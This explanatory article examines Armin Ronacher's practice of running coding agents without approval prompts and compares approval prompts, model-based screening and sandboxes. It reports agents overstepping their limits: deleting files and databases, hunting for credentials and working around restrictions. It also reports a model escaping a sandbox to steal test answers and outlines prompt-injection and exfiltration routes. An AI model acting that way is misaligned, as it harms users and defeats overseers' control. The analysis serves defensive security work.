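# Armin Ronacher on running coding agents without approval prompts

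## What is at stake when a coding agent runs without asking

In June 2025 Armin Ronacher, the programmer who created the Flask web framework, wrote on his blog that he disables all permission checks in his coding agent. A coding agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses and runs actions, such as editing files or running commands, to finish a programming task. Ronacher used Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, which by default asked for his approval before it changed a file or ran a command. He turned these prompts off with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, using a shortcut he named `claude-yolo`. Programmers informally call running any coding agent this way YOLO mode. Ronacher conceded that people could call it irresponsible. He also expected the post to age very poorly because the tools were changing so much from month to month, so the date of each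 of his statements matters.

Ronacher also wrote Jinja2, which Python programs use to generate web pages, and spent a decade at Sentry, which sells error-monitoring software. His last position there was Vice President of Platform, according to EuroPython's *Armin Ronacher*, a speaker biography from the 2025 conference. He left that year and founded a company called Earendil. Simon Willison, a programmer whose blog follows coding agents closely, explained in September 2025 why he listens to Ronacher. Willison wrote that the idea that AI writes 90% of code had previously come mostly from people who sell AI tools, but now Ronacher, who has created many widely used open-source projects, was reporting more than 90% for one component at his new company.

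Ronacher stopped approving commands before they ran, but he still reviewed the resulting code. In *A Year Of Vibes*, Ronacher (2025) looked back in December on a year of working "almost entirely hands-off" and wrote that he still reviewed a lot and treated the work as regular software engineering. He also wrote that he disliked the word "agent" because he thought agency and responsibility should stay with humans.

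### The agent cycle and the approval prompt

A language model on its own produces only text. A coding agent wraps the model in a program that supplies tools, which are functions that read or change a file, run a terminal command or fetch a web page. After the programmer types a task, the model requests a tool, the program runs it, and the result goes back to the model as more text. The model then produces its next request from everything it has received so far. The cycle ends when the model returns a final answer without another request. Ronacher called the basic design "just a loop" in a November 2025 post that Willison excerpted, but added that the differences between tools still make a good agent hard to build.

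Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example "fix the failing tests". The model requests a run of the test suite, and the program returns the error messages. The model then requests a search for the relevant source files, their contents, an edit, and another test run to check whether the edit worked. A bigger job can chain dozens of these actions. Claude Code can run any command that its user could type into the terminal. On a programmer's own computer, that usually includes commands that use the programmer's accounts to publish code, change a database, or start and stop servers.

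An approval prompt pauses the agent after the model requests an action and before the program carries it out. For example, if the model requests a command that deletes a folder, the program displays the command and runs it only if the user accepts. Claude Code works this way in Manual mode, where the agent can read project files without asking but needs approval for most edits, shell commands and network requests.

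With `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, the program carries out each request without waiting for approval, but a few checks remain. According to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a user's rules forbidding particular commands still apply. The program also still asks before running a command that would delete the home directory or the root of the disk, and it refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. This check covers only two deletion commands and can miss some ways of writing them, and a user can switch it off with a setting called `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. These details describe the 2026 program, but Ronacher was writing about a version more than a year older. Anthropic says the mode "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions" and tells users to keep it inside isolated environments.

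Even so, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the checks off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### Destruction and exfiltration

The most obvious risk is that the agent destroys something. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a case from September 2026 in which an agent was repairing software for analysing stock-options data. Part of the job was to rebuild a testing environment that contained junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. It also wrecked the project's Git repository, the store of earlier versions from which a programmer would normally recover. Developers on Reddit blamed the lack of a remote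 backup, which is fair, but the backup was only needed because of what the agent did.

Databases are exposed in the same way. In April, Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the coding agent Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. A user can interrupt an agent by pressing a key, but nine seconds leaves little time to notice a problem. The veteran programmer Steve Yegge, whom Willison quoted in July 2025, gave an agent access to his production systems, and it promptly wiped a database password and locked his network. Yegge enjoys giving his agents more and more freedom, but he still called running them with permission checks disabled "dangerous and stupid".

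The harm a destructive action does depends largely on whether anyone can reverse it. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, and the user can restore that copy. These copies cover only file edits. Anthropic notes that no such checkpoint exists for actions on remote systems, such as databases and deployments.

Exfiltration is the sending of private data, such as source code or keys, to someone who should not have it. It can happen without breaking anything, and the programmer may not notice. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a routine code review in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file. The assistant collected all the variables on the computer, where programs often keep secrets, and leaked live passwords. Anthropic recorded a near miss among its own staff. After a report failed to upload to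 an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but a second model screening the agent's actions blocked the attempt.

A backup cannot undo a leak. An owner who learns that a password has leaked can replace it, but nobody can take back source code once a stranger has a copy.

Security researchers at Google make a similar division. In a paper that Willison reviewed in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), they name "rogue actions" and "sensitive data disclosure" as the two main risks of agents. Rogue actions cover more than destruction, since they include anything an agent does that is harmful or against policy.

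### Mistakes and prompt injection

In all the incidents above, the agents went wrong without an attacker's involvement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes two ways this happens. In the first, the agent understands the task but goes further than its user would have approved. A user at Anthropic asked for a cleanup of old branches (parallel lines of work in a repository), and the agent listed branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. Another agent ran into a login error and started searching the computer's settings for other credentials that might work. Anthropic calls this behavior "overeager", and it is hard to catch because each action looks like sensible problem-solving. In the second, the agent is wrong about what it is touching. For example, it treats the database that everybody uses as a test copy. The distinction matters little for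 approval prompts, and both count here as the agent's own mistake.

Anthropic also lists the possibility of a model pursuing its own goal, but wrote in the same article that it had not seen this in practice.

Prompt injection is a deliberate attack in which text that an agent reads contains instructions that the agent then follows. Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also depends on a program mixing trusted and untrusted text. Agents are vulnerable because the user's request, the project's files, the output of commands and the contents of web pages all reach the model as a single sequence of text, and models cannot reliably tell which parts carry the user's authority. An agent may therefore follow an instruction in a web page as if the user had given it. The attack will not work every time, since a model's responses vary from run to run, but an attacker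 can try many wordings on many targets. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a person persuades a model to say something that its maker forbids. A programmer can easily dismiss jailbreaking as an embarrassment for the model's maker, but prompt injection harms the programmer.

Either harm can result from an accident or an attack. A hostile page can instruct an agent to delete files as well as steal them, and an agent can publish a secret without an attacker's involvement. The distinction still matters because a precaution that works against accidents may fail against an attacker who has studied it. In August 2026 Willison wrote that he worried more about prompt injection than about accidents. Ronacher (2025) had acknowledged both a year earlier in *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools*, a post about the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a standard way to connect agents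 to external tools). He remarked that Claude "mostly doesn't delete your machine" and that it is clearly open to prompt injection.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, four days after Ronacher's post on his working habits, Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from an agent that has all three.

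Suppose a programmer asks an agent with open internet access to fix an obscure error in a private repository. The agent searches for the error message and opens a page that an attacker wrote. Among ordinary advice, the page includes an instruction for AI tools to send the project's configuration file, which contains a database password, to a certain address for diagnosis. The model treats this as part of its instructions and requests the upload. Because the agent is in YOLO mode, the program runs the upload command without first showing it to the programmer for approval.

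The attack needed the private repository for something to steal, the hostile page for the instruction to steal it, and the open connection to get it out. Willison therefore advised people who assemble their own tools to avoid combining all three. That is hard for programmers to follow, because an agent in an ordinary terminal has access to the source code, reads documentation and other people's code as part of the job, and can send a web request with a single command. Blocking the way out is also difficult, because any web request can carry data, even one that only loads an image.

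The trifecta is a test only for theft by an attacker. Hostile text and a tool that can delete files are enough for an attacker to make an agent delete the repository. An agent can also leak a password by mistake, without reading any hostile text.

### Four ways to run an agent

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* (September 2026 version) separates the setting for whether an agent asks before it acts from the setting for what its actions can reach. The dispute over Ronacher's practice is about four combinations of these settings.

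- The user approves each action. This is Manual mode, and it was the usual way to run Claude Code when Ronacher wrote his post.
- A second model screens the actions. Anthropic announced such a system, auto mode, in March 2026 in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and in August made it the default on its individual and team plans. Routine reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. For most other actions, the screening model looks at what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, but not at the files and web pages that the agent has read, so hostile text in them cannot sway it directly. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. In August 2025 Ronacher described a simpler check in Claude Code, in which a small, fast model looked over each shell command before it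 ran.
- The agent runs freely in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network addresses and credentials a program can reach. Nobody approves anything, and the protection lies in how little there is to damage or steal. When Willison watched a talk in June 2025 in which Ronacher recommended skipping the checks, he wrote that he had not been brave enough to do so himself. He planned to start, inside a Docker container, which is one kind of sandbox.
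- The agent runs freely on the programmer's own machine, with that person's files, accounts and keys. Ronacher's post of June 2025 mentioned Docker as a way to manage the risk, then added that going without it worked surprisingly well for anyone who could watch the agent a bit.

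## Ronacher's case for switching off approval prompts

In June 2025, Ronacher described how he worked and what he gained from it, and in August he explained why he thought the usual protections achieved little.

### How he worked in June 2025

Ronacher wrote his post of 12 June because readers had asked about his practices. He assigned the agent a job, waited for it to finish, and rarely interrupted it unless the job was small. He used his code editor mostly for final edits. He said little about safety, remarking that the agent worked "surprisingly well" without Docker and adding only "YMMV" (your mileage may vary). He gave no measurements to support the remark.

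An example in Ronacher's post suggests why he did not want approval prompts. The agent tried to start his development server and got an error because the server was already running. It then read the log to find the server's address and went on to test a new feature in a browser. In Manual mode, the agent could have stopped for approval at several of those steps, even though Ronacher would have had nothing to decide.

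The agent sometimes forgot that the server was running and started a second copy, so Ronacher changed the program that starts the server to return an error if it is already running. He wrote that tools need protection against "an LLM chaos monkey using them completely wrong". He built this protection into the tool itself, so it works only for mistakes he had already seen or could imagine.

Willison (2025), in *Agentic Coding*, summarised a talk by Ronacher on 29 June. According to Willison, Ronacher said that skipping the permission checks "unlocks a huge amount of productivity". Ronacher also let Claude Code work through a signed-in browser and use GitHub's command-line tool to deal with automated builds. An agent with that access can do damage on other people's servers under Ronacher's name.

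### "Security Is A Sham"

By 18 August 2025, Ronacher had built a tool that let Claude run any Python code it wrote. Under the heading "Security Is A Sham", he asked whether the tool removed a protection. He complained that Claude Code slowed the agent down by having a smaller model check each shell command. But he conceded that this check might be part of why Claude mostly leaves its user's machine intact, and that his Python tool might remove some of the remaining safety.

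He then argued that the loss hardly matters. Programmers already let agents write code and run tests. A test is a program, so an agent that can write and run one can do anything the user's account allows. Ronacher called this "the same kind of bad" as `eval()`, a Python function that runs whatever code it receives. Another tool for running code therefore adds little danger, and guarding it achieves little, because the agent can do the same things through the tests or the shell.

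Ronacher still called agents "inherently unsafe", doubted that even a sandbox would contain a smarter model, and expected that "the day of reckoning will come for all of us". But he wrote that, for now, protections don't matter and people can explore what agents can do.

Ronacher was comparing one tool with another here and did not mention approval prompts, but his argument extends to them. Suppose an agent asks to run a project's tests. The prompt shows the same short command whatever the test files contain, so a user who accepts it also accepts any line in those files that uploads a password. In Manual mode the agent would also have asked before writing the files, so the user could have noticed the line earlier, but only by reading every edit closely.

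Claude Code users can write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic similarly considers a rule that exempts Python practically the same as one that exempts every shell command.

The argument is much weaker for accidents. An attacker who controls an agent can hide a theft inside a test, but an agent that has misjudged its task usually requests the harmful command openly. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. In a larger case, Anthropic found Claude trying to kill processes across about two thousand parts of a cluster and queueing deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A person who read them could also have stopped them, even though the agent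 could in theory have done the same damage through a test file.

Pausing for approval helps only if the user can see the danger in the command. In the case of the 48,000 deleted files, a prompt would probably have shown an ordinary-looking test folder, and a careful user might well have approved the command.

### Why Pi does not ask

Mario Zechner, a programmer and friend of Ronacher's, built a coding agent called Pi that has no approval prompts. Its model can read, write and edit files and run shell commands with all the user's privileges, and no smaller model checks the commands first.

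Zechner (2025) explained the decision in November in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*. He called the security measures in other coding agents "mostly security theater", because an agent that can write and run code can get around them. In his view, only cutting off the network would prevent exfiltration, and an agent without a network is mostly useless. He had read Willison's proposals for separating trusted from untrusted text and thought they added enormous complexity without solving the problem. He concluded that Pi might as well make YOLO mode the only option, since everybody uses it anyway to get work done. He advised anyone uncomfortable with this to run Pi in a container, or to choose another tool if they needed "(faux) guardrails".

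Zechner's reasoning goes further than Ronacher's, since he applied it directly to approval prompts and released a product based on it. But it has the same gap, because he was writing about hostile text and stolen data and gave no reason to think that a prompt is useless when an agent is about to delete the wrong folder.

In *Pi*, Ronacher (2026) wrote on 31 January that he now used Pi almost exclusively. He praised its reliability and the agent's ability to write its own extensions, and he endorsed the idea behind it: models are very good at writing and running code, "so embrace this". Extensions can also intercept commands, and one of Ronacher's redirected calls to Python's usual package installer to a program he preferred. A user who wanted approval prompts in Pi could presumably add them the same way, but Ronacher mentioned no such extension of his own.

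In *Mario and Earendil*, Ronacher (2026) announced in April that Zechner was joining his company, Earendil. Earendil acquired Pi the same year, according to the conference page for *The Friction Is Your Judgment*, a talk by Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro (2026). Since then Ronacher has had a commercial interest in Pi, an agent that runs without approval prompts.

### Did he change his mind in 2026?

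In slides from July, Ronacher's company Earendil (2026) criticised the big AI platforms for encouraging people to give up their agency and let agents "do the full job". The complaint is about who directs the work and who controls the software, so it is compatible with letting an agent run commands without asking, even though some of what he and Earendil published that year sounds like a retreat from that practice.

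The September posts come closer. In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026) described leaving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to work on a version of Python for 35 hours with no oversight. It added 75,000 lines of code for about $1,200 and, in his judgment, delivered nothing of value. He wrote that he could not trust the model much and had to review its code more. He also noticed that, unlike earlier models, it kept going when left unattended. His conclusions were about code quality, and he did not propose approving the agent's commands.

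One of his complaints nonetheless bears on his advice of June 2025. Astra tended to work through dense, compressed Python scripts, and in one case it used the shell to run Python, which ran Node.js, which ran PowerShell. Ronacher found this unreadable for humans and wished "good luck" to anyone trying to follow along. In 2025 he had suggested that people who skipped Docker watch the agent instead. If he can no longer follow the commands, watching protects him less than it did. Approval prompts are weakened just as much, since the user would have to judge the same unreadable script before accepting it. Ronacher drew neither conclusion himself.

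Five days later, in *P(doom)*, Ronacher wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic could apparently be unaware of what their systems were doing. He found it preposterous that people shrugged when OpenAI's agents were "committing actual crimes". He held the companies responsible and did not connect this to his own settings. He did not retract his 2025 statements about permission checks in any of these posts.

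### The case for stopping

The most direct objection comes from *--dangerously-skip-permissions* (January 2026), a post named after the Claude Code option and published on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Its writer had noticed that people who work on AI safety often let coding agents run completely unrestricted, and called this "a bad standard to have".

The writer grants that someone who lets Claude run and test code on their own computer will probably be fine, as of January 2026. But models improve every couple of months, and people keep their old habits. A programmer who turned off the checks when the worst likely outcome was a few lost files will still have them off when an agent can do much more harm, and nothing in between may prompt them to reconsider. So the writer asks people to state in advance what risk they would accept, such as a small chance of losing every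 file, and to notice when the actual risk exceeds it.

The LessWrong writer agrees that agents are very useful and expects them to become more so, but doubts that anyone can work out whether the productivity of YOLO mode is worth the danger. The benefits are concrete and felt daily, while the risks stay invisible, and both come from the same abilities. The writer therefore recommends first setting hard limits on the possible damage, then getting as much work as possible out of the agent within those limits.

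Some people in AI safety have a different excuse: only a future superintelligence matters, and no permission setting would stop one. The writer answers that a far less capable agent can still run malicious code or steal sensitive information, and that this risk is worth addressing now, just as people should clear asbestos from their roofs even if a nuclear power threatens their country.

Ronacher's later posts support the central worry. Within eight months he described a model that kept going where earlier ones had stopped, and listed attacks by OpenAI's agents on outside systems. Those agents belonged to a laboratory and weren't running on a programmer's laptop, but they show that agents' abilities changed quickly while the option to skip permissions kept the same name.

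The writer of the objection wants limits on the damage, but does not defend approval prompts or recommend a particular method. One commenter suggested Docker, and another already ran Claude Code with the checks off inside a container. A third reported getting about 100 permission requests an hour from Claude Code and approving them without looking closely. Ronacher had named Docker too, so the disagreement is over his remark that people can do without it.

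### What users do with the prompts

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August it put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove much on its own, because most commands are routine and an attentive user would accept nearly all of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is more telling because it shows that they do push back when the question seems worth reading. As of June 2026, 62% of users had either bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, so Zechner was exaggerating when he said "everybody", but not wildly.

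Anthropic also tested directly whether people pay attention to approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which is the pattern fatigue would produce.

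The testers were not working on their own projects, and programmers whose own files are at stake may look more carefully. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Even so, 13.6% is very low for a command chosen to be obviously dangerous, and it is strong evidence for Ronacher's side of this dispute. The prompts usually give most people much less protection than they appear to.

### A model in place of the user

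Anthropic's auto mode, described earlier, is a direct attempt to close the gap that Ronacher pointed out. The screening model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, it checks again with longer reasoning. It is supposed to judge what an action would really do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model should evaluate the script's contents and not just the short command that starts it.

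It also tries to work out what the user has authorised, and treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 52 | Missed 17% |
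| Artificial attempts at exfiltration | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate matters most for accidents, though 52 cases are too few to estimate it precisely. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed change, the model treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The quick first decision missed only 6.6% of these cases, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

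Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping the checks, and arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The August study suggests that few people review that carefully. When Anthropic gave auto mode the same dangerous commands the testers had seen, it blocked 89% of them and did no worse as sessions grew longer.

Results against attackers are harder to interpret. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial examples, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the system. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the checks off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so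 there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to block. The attacks were also tuned to an older Claude model, and a real attacker could tune theirs to the current one.

In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (August 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time. Rehberger concluded that unattended agents should run in a sandbox, and Willison agreed that no other option is safe if an attacker might target them.

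## What containers and micro-VMs protect, and what they leave exposed

A sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs, so it doesn't depend on the user paying attention. In his June 2025 post, Ronacher suggested Docker and named container-use as a tool to watch. Container-use instructs agents to run their experiments entirely inside Docker containers. Ronacher presented it as a way to run several agents at once without their files and databases colliding, not as a safety measure.

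### From "better sandboxes" to a policy on every system call

Ronacher (2025) next raised the subject in July, writing in *Tools* that "we might need to build better sandboxes". He was discussing where to run programs that models write, rather than attacks or accidents. He argued that models should solve tasks by writing such programs instead of calling MCP tools one at a time.

In the August post where he called security a sham, Ronacher suggested that the way to protect agents might be to intercept every system call and apply a policy to it. A system call is a request a program makes to the operating system's kernel when it needs to open a file, start another program or use the network. An agent can hide an upload inside an innocent-looking test, but the test still has to make a system call to send anything.

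He immediately doubted that this would hold. He had watched agents get around protections "in pretty creative ways", and he asked what would stop an even cleverer model from getting around the policy too. He also thought the available interfaces were "too low-level to support protection well". He didn't elaborate, but one example is a check on system calls, which can detect that a program is sending four kilobytes to GitHub but not whether they contain a bug fix or a password.

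Google's gVisor sandbox was already close to his idea. It handles most of a container's system calls itself, so few reach the host's kernel. But according to gVisor's *Security Model*, an attacker doesn't need to break out of a container if the host runs a vulnerable service that the container can reach over the network.

### Python without a network

By October, Ronacher was using a much narrower sandbox for a different kind of agent. In *Building an Agent That Leverages Throwaway Code*, Ronacher (2025) described his experiments at Earendil with agents that write short programs for non-programming work. The programs run in Pyodide, a standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. WebAssembly code runs inside another program, here Node.js, and can reach anything outside only through that program.

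The Python code can use a file system but not the network. Ronacher intercepts file system operations, so a file can represent a resource elsewhere. In his demonstration, he asked the agent to find the current IP address and make a picture of it. The agent's code opened `/network/current-ip` as an ordinary file. The program outside the sandbox then made a web request and returned the answer as the file's contents. The agent drew the picture and saved it in an output folder, and the outer program collected it from there.

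The Python code could only choose from the files Ronacher offered, never a web address, and he could make some of those files read-only. Python code is written as if files open immediately, but a web request takes time, so Ronacher paused the thread running Python while a second thread fetched the data.

Code confined like this cannot send a stolen file to an attacker unless data written to one of its folders can reach the attacker. But this confinement suits agents that need little more than Python and a few files. Ronacher's coding agent also needed a development server, a browser and a database client, and he did not say in the October post that he had changed how he ran it.

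### What plain Docker protects

Suppose a programmer runs a coding agent in a Docker container, mounts the repository so that the agent can edit it, and leaves the network open.

The container has its own file system, so an agent that deletes the home directory deletes only the container's. The programmer's photographs, other projects and login keys survive unless someone mounted them too. The repository is mounted, so the agent works on the real folder, not a copy, and can destroy uncommitted work and the `.git` folder that holds the project's history. A copy on a server survives if the agent has no credentials to overwrite it.

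Docker could have limited the damage when an agent followed links out of a test folder and deleted 48,000 files. If the live files had been outside the mounted folder, the links would not have reached them.

A container does much less to prevent theft. The agent can send anything it can read out over the open network, including the source code, a password in a configuration file and any key that the programmer passed into the container. All three parts of the lethal trifecta are still there. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's advice from that year to skip permission prompts only in a container without internet access. But as Zechner had objected, an agent without a network can't do much useful work.

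A container shares the host's kernel, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw can escape. A micro-VM has its own kernel, which makes escape harder. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) cautions against calling containers, micro-VMs and WebAssembly modules all "isolated", since each has a different boundary and fails in different ways. But the choice among them hardly matters for data theft over an open network, because a program can send the data out without escaping.

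### Gondolin's supervised network

Earendil's own sandbox, Gondolin, is a micro-VM that tries to solve the network problem. The *Gondolin Documentation* says that isolating the computation "isn't enough" because agents increasingly run code that no human has reviewed, and that code often needs credentials and network access.

The documentation names no author, so these are the company's reasons and not necessarily Ronacher's, although he co-founded the company. Earendil now publishes both a coding agent with no built-in restrictions and a sandbox that could add them. When Ronacher wrote about Pi in January 2026, he described its extensions at length without mentioning Gondolin or any other sandbox. Gondolin's design resembles both the interception he imagined in August 2025 and the file system he built that October, but any direct influence of those posts on Gondolin is an inference.

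Gondolin uses QEMU, a program that emulates a computer, to start a small Linux system in under a second. The emulated computer is the guest, and the programmer's real computer is the host. Earendil's *Gondolin Security Design* treats everything in the guest as potentially hostile and leaves all decisions about files and the network to a program on the host.

Earendil's *Architecture Overview* explains that when the agent opens or changes something in a shared folder, the guest sends the host a message, and the host controls the response. The host can use a real folder, make the folder read-only, or keep the files in memory so that they disappear afterwards.

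The guest also appears to have an ordinary network connection, but the host receives all its traffic. The host blocks everything except web requests, domain-name lookups and exceptions that the programmer has set up. Gondolin installs its own certificate in the guest so that the host can decrypt encrypted web requests. If the destination is on the programmer's allowlist, the host sends a new request on the guest's behalf. It also checks every redirect, so an allowed site cannot send the agent to a forbidden one.

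Domain-name lookups can also leak data. A program could look up a name that starts with a stolen password and ends in an attacker's domain, and the attacker's server would receive the password in the lookup. By default, Gondolin answers these lookups itself with made-up addresses, so they never leave the computer.

### The GitHub token example

In Earendil's introductory example, a program in the guest uses a GitHub account without having the account's token, the secret that works as its password. The programmer lists `api.github.com` as the only allowed address and gives the host program the real token, under the name `GITHUB_TOKEN`, to use only with that address.

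1. The guest starts with a variable called `GITHUB_TOKEN`, but its value is a random placeholder beginning with `GONDOLIN_SECRET_`. An agent that prints the variable sees only the placeholder.
2. The agent requests the account's details from `https://api.github.com/user` and puts the placeholder in the request's header, where the token would normally go.
3. The host program decrypts the request, confirms that the address is allowed, replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub.
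4. GitHub returns the account's details, and the host program passes them to the agent.

If the agent tries to contact an attacker's server instead, the host program blocks the request. If the programmer has also allowed a second site, such as a package registry, the agent can contact it, but not with the GitHub placeholder in a header, because the token is assigned to GitHub alone. If the agent puts the placeholder in a message body, Gondolin doesn't replace it, so the recipient gets a useless string.

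The agent can still use the token without being able to read it. If the token allows creating public repositories, an agent following hostile instructions can publish the programmer's private code in one, because Gondolin will add the real token to that request too. Earendil tells users to assume that an allowed host can receive any data the guest can read. An agent can also try to publish private material without an attacker's involvement. In Anthropic's near miss, Claude tried to put an internal report on a public code-sharing site.

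A programmer can reduce this risk by issuing a token with fewer permissions, or by having the host program block certain kinds of request to GitHub. The token can also leak if an allowed server repeats the headers it receives, because the reply would carry the real value into the guest.

In a May 2026 note on how Anthropic contains Claude, one of his *58 posts tagged “sandboxing”*, Willison mentions that the company had missed the risk of data leaving through its own address, `api.anthropic.com`.

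### Willison's case for a sandbox first

Willison agrees with Ronacher about the benefits of YOLO mode. In September 2025 he called it "so dangerous" but also key to the most productive results, because an agent that stops for approval is much worse at trying one solution after another. Besides destruction and theft, he warned that attackers could use the programmer's machine to attack somebody else. Programmers could use a sandbox, use someone else's computer, or take the risk and hope to catch mistakes in time. He thought most people took the risk.

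He preferred to run agents on someone else's computer, for example through GitHub Codespaces, which provides a temporary container on Microsoft's servers. He wrote that the worst outcomes there were that an attacker might steal the code he had put in the container or that bad code might end up in the attached repository. He considered Docker a reasonable risk for most people, even though programs sometimes escape from containers, and he recommended restricting the network to trusted hosts.

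Willison's argument is strongest where he shares Ronacher's premise that an agent able to run code can do anything its process can do. Ronacher saw little point in guarding individual tools, while Willison concludes that the process itself should have access to less. In March 2026 he described an attack on an agent from the data company Snowflake. The agent ran `cat` commands without approval because `cat` normally just displays files, and an attacker got it to run one containing a second command that downloaded and ran malware. The list of safe commands didn't prevent this, but a sandbox that blocked the attacker's server would have stopped the download however the command was written.

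In November 2026 Willison released tools based on this idea. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes a design in which the agent runs on the user's Mac as usual but sends its commands to a separate Linux system. He preferred this to putting the agent inside the sandbox because it prevents the agent from modifying itself or its immediate surroundings and makes the boundary easier to audit. By default, the commands have no network access and can reach only the folders the user has mounted. When the user allows a host, a proxy can add API keys to requests so that, as in Gondolin, the agent never sees them.

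The tools work with Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Pi users start the sandbox with one command and the agent with another. The second command replaces Pi's built-in tools with versions that run in the sandbox. Users can therefore work without approval prompts, while the agent can't access anything on the computer outside the sandbox.

Willison thinks the model-based checks in Claude Code and Codex appear to work well, but they rely on a model judging each action correctly, while a sandbox does not. He considers this difference especially important for people who use cheaper models or run models on their own computers, because such models make more mistakes and are easier to attack.

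Limiting an agent to the folders and hosts a project needs is a better answer to Ronacher's 2025 position than approval prompts are. It keeps nearly all of the speed he wanted and protects against accidents and many attacks without anyone having to watch. However, the programmer has to decide what each project needs, and the agent will fail at some tasks if a necessary folder or host is left out.

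### When the code leaves the sandbox

Programmers use agents to write code that will eventually run outside the sandbox. Suppose an attacker gets a sandboxed agent to change a project's Makefile, a file of shortcuts for common commands. The next time the programmer types `make dev` in an ordinary terminal, the new instructions run with all of the programmer's privileges, and the attacker reaches the machine even though the sandbox worked as designed.

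The cryptographer Matthew Green raised a version of this objection in an October 2025 Hacker News discussion of Willison's talk *Living Dangerously with Claude*. He argued that an agent with no network access could hide a secret in the code it was writing, for example in invisible characters, and the secret would get out once the programmer published the code. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek replied that programmers review code from strangers all the time and should not merge anything they do not understand. Green answered that nobody can review 7,000 lines a day well, and that there are too many ways to hide a secret.

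Willison asked Green for a worst case, then came up with one himself. In his scenario, an attacker uses hostile text to get the agent to encode all its environment variables and put them in a hidden comment on the website's terms-and-conditions page, then waits for the page to go live. He called it "a pretty great exfiltration vector", and Ptacek agreed that it was a real concern.

Gondolin's placeholders would protect the token in this scenario, since the hidden comment would contain only the placeholder, but they would not protect a password in a file the agent could read. Green thought the most effective precaution was to keep sensitive data away from the agent, which is hard when the sensitive data is the code itself. Review also helps, and Ronacher still reviewed his agent's code in 2025, but Green is right that review becomes less effective as agents write more code.

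### When the sandbox fails

An incident in July 2026 partly answered the question Ronacher had raised in August 2025 about cleverer models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model, with its guardrails turned off, when the model broke out of its sandbox and then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Ptacek, whom Willison quoted, was unimpressed by the sandbox and thought an openly available model from 2025 with the right tools could have escaped from similar ones. In September, Schneier (2026) warned in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain an agent with strong hacking abilities.

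Earendil says that Gondolin does not defend against escapes from QEMU. But Gondolin runs QEMU with few emulated devices and no display, which leaves less to attack.

OpenAI's model was taking a hacking test, so its escape is weak evidence of how often an agent would attack its sandbox while fixing a bug. Configuration mistakes are a more ordinary danger. After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations. Claude did not need to escape. Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding with the company running the tests. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

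That same month, Green questioned whether sandboxes are sufficient even when no agent escapes its own. In a passage Willison quoted, Green described agents in separate sandboxes that discovered they could leave instructions for one another in a shared package cache, a store of downloaded software, and these instructions changed what the other agents did. He thought this had the elements of a worm, an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next, and that it could spread between personal agents through email, Slack or shared documents.

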